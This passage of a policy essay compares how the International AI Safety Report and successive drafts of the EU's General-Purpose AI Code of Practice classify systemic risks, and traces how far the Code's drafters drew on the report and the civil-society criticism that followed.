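| Manipulation | Malicious use | Listed | Specified |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Listed | Specified |
| Automated AI research | No heading of its own | Listed | Part of loss of control |
| Bias and discrimination | Malfunction | Listed | Example to consider |
| Privacy | Systemic | Optional | Example to consider |
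| Environment | Systemic | Optional | Example to consider |
| Market concentration | Systemic | Absent | "Concentration of power" is an example to consider |
| Job losses | Systemic | Absent | Absent |
| Copyright | Systemic | Separate section | Separate chapter |

The interim report covers all four risks in the final chapter, but not under "systemic risks", a term it uses for harms that come from the wide use of AI across a society. Under the AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

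The AI Act and the report can classify the same risk differently. If a frontier model helped a small group make a pathogen, that would be a systemic risk under the Act but malicious use in the report. If cheap, less advanced models took over most clerical work, the job losses would be a systemic risk in the report, but the Act's definition probably wouldn't cover them because they wouldn't depend on the most advanced capabilities. Comparing only the risks that each text calls "systemic" would therefore exaggerate how much the two disagree.

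Companies that sign the Code must always assess the four risks specified in the final list, and must define measurable tiers for each based on what a model can do. For any other risk, the company first determines whether it is systemic, and can use looser criteria if tiers don't suit it.

### Weapons risks in three texts

The interim report covers weapons under "dual-use science", meaning research that can serve both medicine and weapons. It concentrates on the life sciences and says AI could increase the risk by giving more people access to expertise and by raising the maximum harm an attack could do. It found no strong evidence that AI systems at the time posed this risk.

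In November 2024 the Code's chairs wrote about "dual-use science risks" that enable chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Their list is longer than the interim report's and includes no discussion of evidence, as one would expect from a list of duties.

By July 2025, the Code no longer used the phrase "dual-use science". The final text, available as the *Safety & Security Chapter* on a site hosted by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, describes the risk as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors or increasing the impact they can achieve. This wording is close to the two routes in the interim report. The chairs had added the reference to barriers in the second draft and the reference to impact in the third. The final text also covers accidents.

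A company that signs must then do the following for its model:

1. It writes scenarios of how the model could contribute to such an attack.
2. It tests the model, using methods at least as good as those a relevant attacker would have for drawing out its capabilities. Independent evaluators normally test it too.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the result with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin, and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable.

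The International AI Safety Report could state that the evidence on a risk was thin without having to produce more. The Code's signatories, however, must produce evidence about their own models, and they accept the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess.

### Where the drafts name the report

Article 56(1) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice. The chairs ended the first draft with examples of the approaches they had reviewed: the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, and the Bletchley Declaration. They did not mention the interim report, which was then six months old, although they must have known about it because Bengio and Privitera were among the signatories.

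A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did name the interim report. The draft listed "coverage" among the considerations used to choose the systemic risks, meaning that major international frameworks sufficiently recognised the risk. Its four examples of such frameworks were the G7 code, the interim report, an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI, and an OECD paper on future AI risks.

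This is the best evidence that the report helped shape EU rules, but it is fairly weak. A coverage test can confirm that others take a risk seriously even if the drafters found that risk elsewhere. The test also can't explain which risks they left out, since the interim report covers job losses and copyright as thoroughly as cyberattacks. The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities probably explains most of these omissions. The chairs maintained that they had used these considerations to create the taxonomy, but they published the considerations only after the first list.

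The AI Office had doubts about this part of the text. In a box above the taxonomy, it pointed out that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all companies, including those that don't sign the Code, and that some of the considerations might belong in its own guidelines. The coverage test and the other practical considerations were gone by March 2025. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs gave a different reason for removing them: they might change or depend on each company's situation.

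The same draft's glossary cites the first full report, then six weeks old, and clearly borrows terminology from it. The chairs took from the report their definition of "fully open" models as those whose weights, code, training data and documentation are all public, with no restrictions on use, modification or sharing. They also noted that their definition of "open-weight" matched the report's.

The final chapter does not name the report. The glossary entries are gone because the chapter no longer uses the terms they defined, and refers instead to models whose parameters are "publicly available for download". The list of four risks takes into account "international approaches", but the chairs do not identify them. They had no rule against naming outside work, since elsewhere in the chapter they mention the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and a report on protecting model weights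 by RAND, an American research organisation.

When companies look for further systemic risks, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and any other initiative the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The AI Office could bring Bengio's report into this process by endorsing it, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

### Borrowing, shared authors or a common source

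The AI Act explains most of the similarity between the lists more simply than the report does, and the chairs could have written nearly the whole list without consulting the interim report. The first draft closely follows the wording of Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which gives examples of systemic risks. The recital mentions weapons "development, design acquisition, or use", the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, discrimination against "individuals, communities or societies", and threats to democratic values and human rights, all of which appear in the first draft with small changes. The recital in turn closely resembles the G7 code of October 2023, which predates the agreement at Bletchley to produce the report.

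"Cyber offence" and "dual-use science" are headings in the interim report and labels in the first draft. The recital doesn't explain this overlap, since it refers to "offensive cyber capabilities" and does not use the phrase "dual-use science". The second draft adds "single points of failures" caused by reliance on a small number of models, an idea that the interim report pairs with market concentration. People who had just spent a year on the report might well have used its labels. But specialists already used all of these terms, and biosecurity researchers had distinguished between easier access and greater harm before either text existed.

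The most likely explanation is that the Code's list of risks came mainly from the Act, some of the labels came from people who had worked on the report, and the chairs then used the interim report as one check on the result. The Code would probably have listed the same four risks without the report.

### The complaint that the Code had left the report behind

The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess. The third moved it to an appendix of other risks for "potential consideration", alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's own examples include discrimination and harm to privacy.

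CDT Europe then joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, The Future Society and 13 other organisations and individuals in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they cited the report to argue that the draft diverged from an international consensus. They quoted the first full report's finding that several harms are "already well established", including abuse imagery, biased outputs and privacy violations. They objected that the draft, which carried Bengio's name, departed from the report he chaired, but did not object to the same people working on both.

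The chairs had explained their decision in the third draft, saying that the risks were serious but that other parts of the AI Act, or laws such as the EU's data protection regulation and its Digital Services Act, dealt with them better. The letter's signatories replied that a company still has a duty to assess systemic risks even if someone else has a duty too, and that how a model is trained and tuned can itself cause these harms. They also rejected the chairs' narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must come from high-impact capabilities, citing a letter from the Act's negotiators.

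The report is good evidence that the harms are real and widespread, but it doesn't settle whether they are specific to the most advanced models, which was the point in dispute and is partly a legal question. Much weaker models can also produce abusive images, which favours the chairs' reading. The letter also says the report recommends ways to address these risks, but the report describes methods and makes no policy recommendations.

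The critics got part of what they wanted. The final list still has only four risks, but the final chapter lists discrimination, privacy and abuse imagery as examples that companies "will draw upon" when they compile their own lists of possible systemic risks. This wording is firmer than "potential consideration", though each company still decides whether such a risk is systemic for its model.

### What the report says about the EU's rules

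Bengio's team have named the Code more readily than the Code's drafters named the report. The November 2025 update, on safeguards and risk management, lists the Code among recent efforts to govern advanced AI. The 2026 edition groups it with China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the G7's reporting framework as signs of a move towards more standard practice on transparency, testing and incident reporting. It adds that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. The EU is one of them, since the AI Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign the Code.

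The report describes the Code without praising it, and praise would not have been an independent verdict, because Bengio helped to write the Code. He and his co-chairs were much less reserved in the statement they issued with the final chapter, calling it "the best framework of its kind in the world" but criticising the Commission's capacity to enforce it. They wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for the Office's work. Bengio's report does some of this work every year, but the chairs did not suggest relying on it and asked the AI Office to set up its own foresight unit.
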